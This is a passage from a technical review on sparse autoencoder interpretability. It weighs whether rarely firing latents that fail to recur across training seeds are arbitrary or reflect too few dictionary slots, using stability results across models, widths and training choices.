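A latent's average effect over a whole text is its firing frequency times its average effect when it fires. If two latents have the same average effect when they fire, but one fires on 1 in 1,000 tokens and the other on 1 in a million, their average effects over the text differ by a factor of 1,000. A low average effect is therefore not evidence that a rare latent is meaningless.

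Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this by removing four unstable latents for every stable one, which roughly equalised the total activity removed. Removing the unstable latents still harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less. Lim and colleagues measured the increase in reconstruction error only on tokens where a latent fires, and that increase predicted stability with an AUROC of 0.80. Unstable latents therefore tend to contribute less even when they fire, but neither result is a comparison of rare and common latents.

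Such measurements are also sensitive to where and how researchers make them. Researchers usually measure a latent's effect at the token where it fires most strongly. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting weights, each with one different training choice. A given latent fired most strongly on the same token in two of these SAEs only 14% of the time. Dividing the effect by the size of the change made to the activations can also reverse a comparison. A rare latent fires on few tokens, so its measured effect depends heavily on each one.

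### Arbitrary latents or too few places?

One explanation for latents that don't recur is that they are arbitrary, with directions that depend on the starting weights. Another is that the model has more rare features than the SAE has places for, so each run represents a different sample of them. The two explanations make different predictions about wider dictionaries:

| Measurement | If rare latents are arbitrary | If there are too few places |
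|---|---|---|
| Number of latents that recur, as width grows | levels off | keeps growing |
| Unmatched latents from a narrow SAE | still have no match in a much wider one | mostly have a match there |
| Unmatched latents as more runs are added | some never find a match | all eventually find one |

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that each activation vector is a sparse sum of features from a fixed set. They prove that a near-optimal dictionary with suitable sparsity represents the most common features. Under this theory, a wider SAE keeps those features and adds rarer ones. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70% of the latents in 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in all five wider SAEs, the largest of which had 131,072 latents.

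Strictly, this theory predicts that every run finds the same features. But if feature frequencies follow Zipf's law, half of the features in an ideal dictionary are at most twice as common as the most common feature left out. Replacing one of these with the omitted feature barely changes the loss, so runs with different starting weights could easily learn different features.

Gerasimov and colleagues' results at different widths allow a check of the first prediction. Multiplying their shares of stable latents by the width gives these numbers:

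| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 latents | Stable, 65,536 latents | Unstable share, narrow and wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 7,300 | 28,300 | 8.0%, 5.1% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 8,400 | 20,700 | 6.2%, 46.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 9,200 | 31,600 | 1.3%, 2.4% |

Across nine combinations of model and layer, the number of stable latents grew by a factor of 2.5 to 6 when the width grew fourfold. If *k* stayed the same, the average latent also fired a quarter as often. Most of the extra latents can't be arbitrary, because thousands of them recur in nearly every run. But they may not represent new features, since different runs could split known features in the same way.

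The comparison across many seeds is less clear. Suppose some of the latents in Paulo and Belrose's SAEs always recur, and the rest are drawn with equal probability from a large pool of features. Each feature in the pool would need about a 7% chance of appearing in a given run to match their results, in which 58% of latents were unmatched with one other run and 35% with eight. The pool would then contain about 290,000 features, of which each run would learn some 20,000. That is possible, but Paulo and Belrose found that a curve that levels off above zero better described the unmatched share, which suggests that some latents would never recur.

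An L1 penalty makes latents much more stable without adding more of them, so a shortage of latents doesn't explain its effect either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained L1 and TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each. At similar sparsity, 0.3% of latents were unstable with L1 and 9.8% with TopK. The L1 SAE reconstructed less of the activations, so it may have left out the features that differ between runs. But Delisle and Tan's penalty stabilised the most important latents without worsening reconstruction. For those latents at least, a better explanation is that TopK training doesn't favour any one of several equally good sets of directions.

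Short training could add to the instability, because a latent that fires on 1 in a million tokens fires only about 1,000 times in a billion tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that recurrence kept improving substantially with more training data. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, the share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

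How rarely a latent fires therefore seems largely unrelated to whether it is arbitrary. Many of the rarer latents in wide dictionaries recur, and many latents that don't recur are fairly common. The evidence is thinnest for latents that fire on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens, where both explanations remain possible. Researchers could use Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs to help decide between them. They would take the rarest unmatched latents from a 16,384-latent SAE and look for them in several 65,536-latent SAEs with other seeds. If most had a match there, the narrow SAEs had too few latents to include them all.
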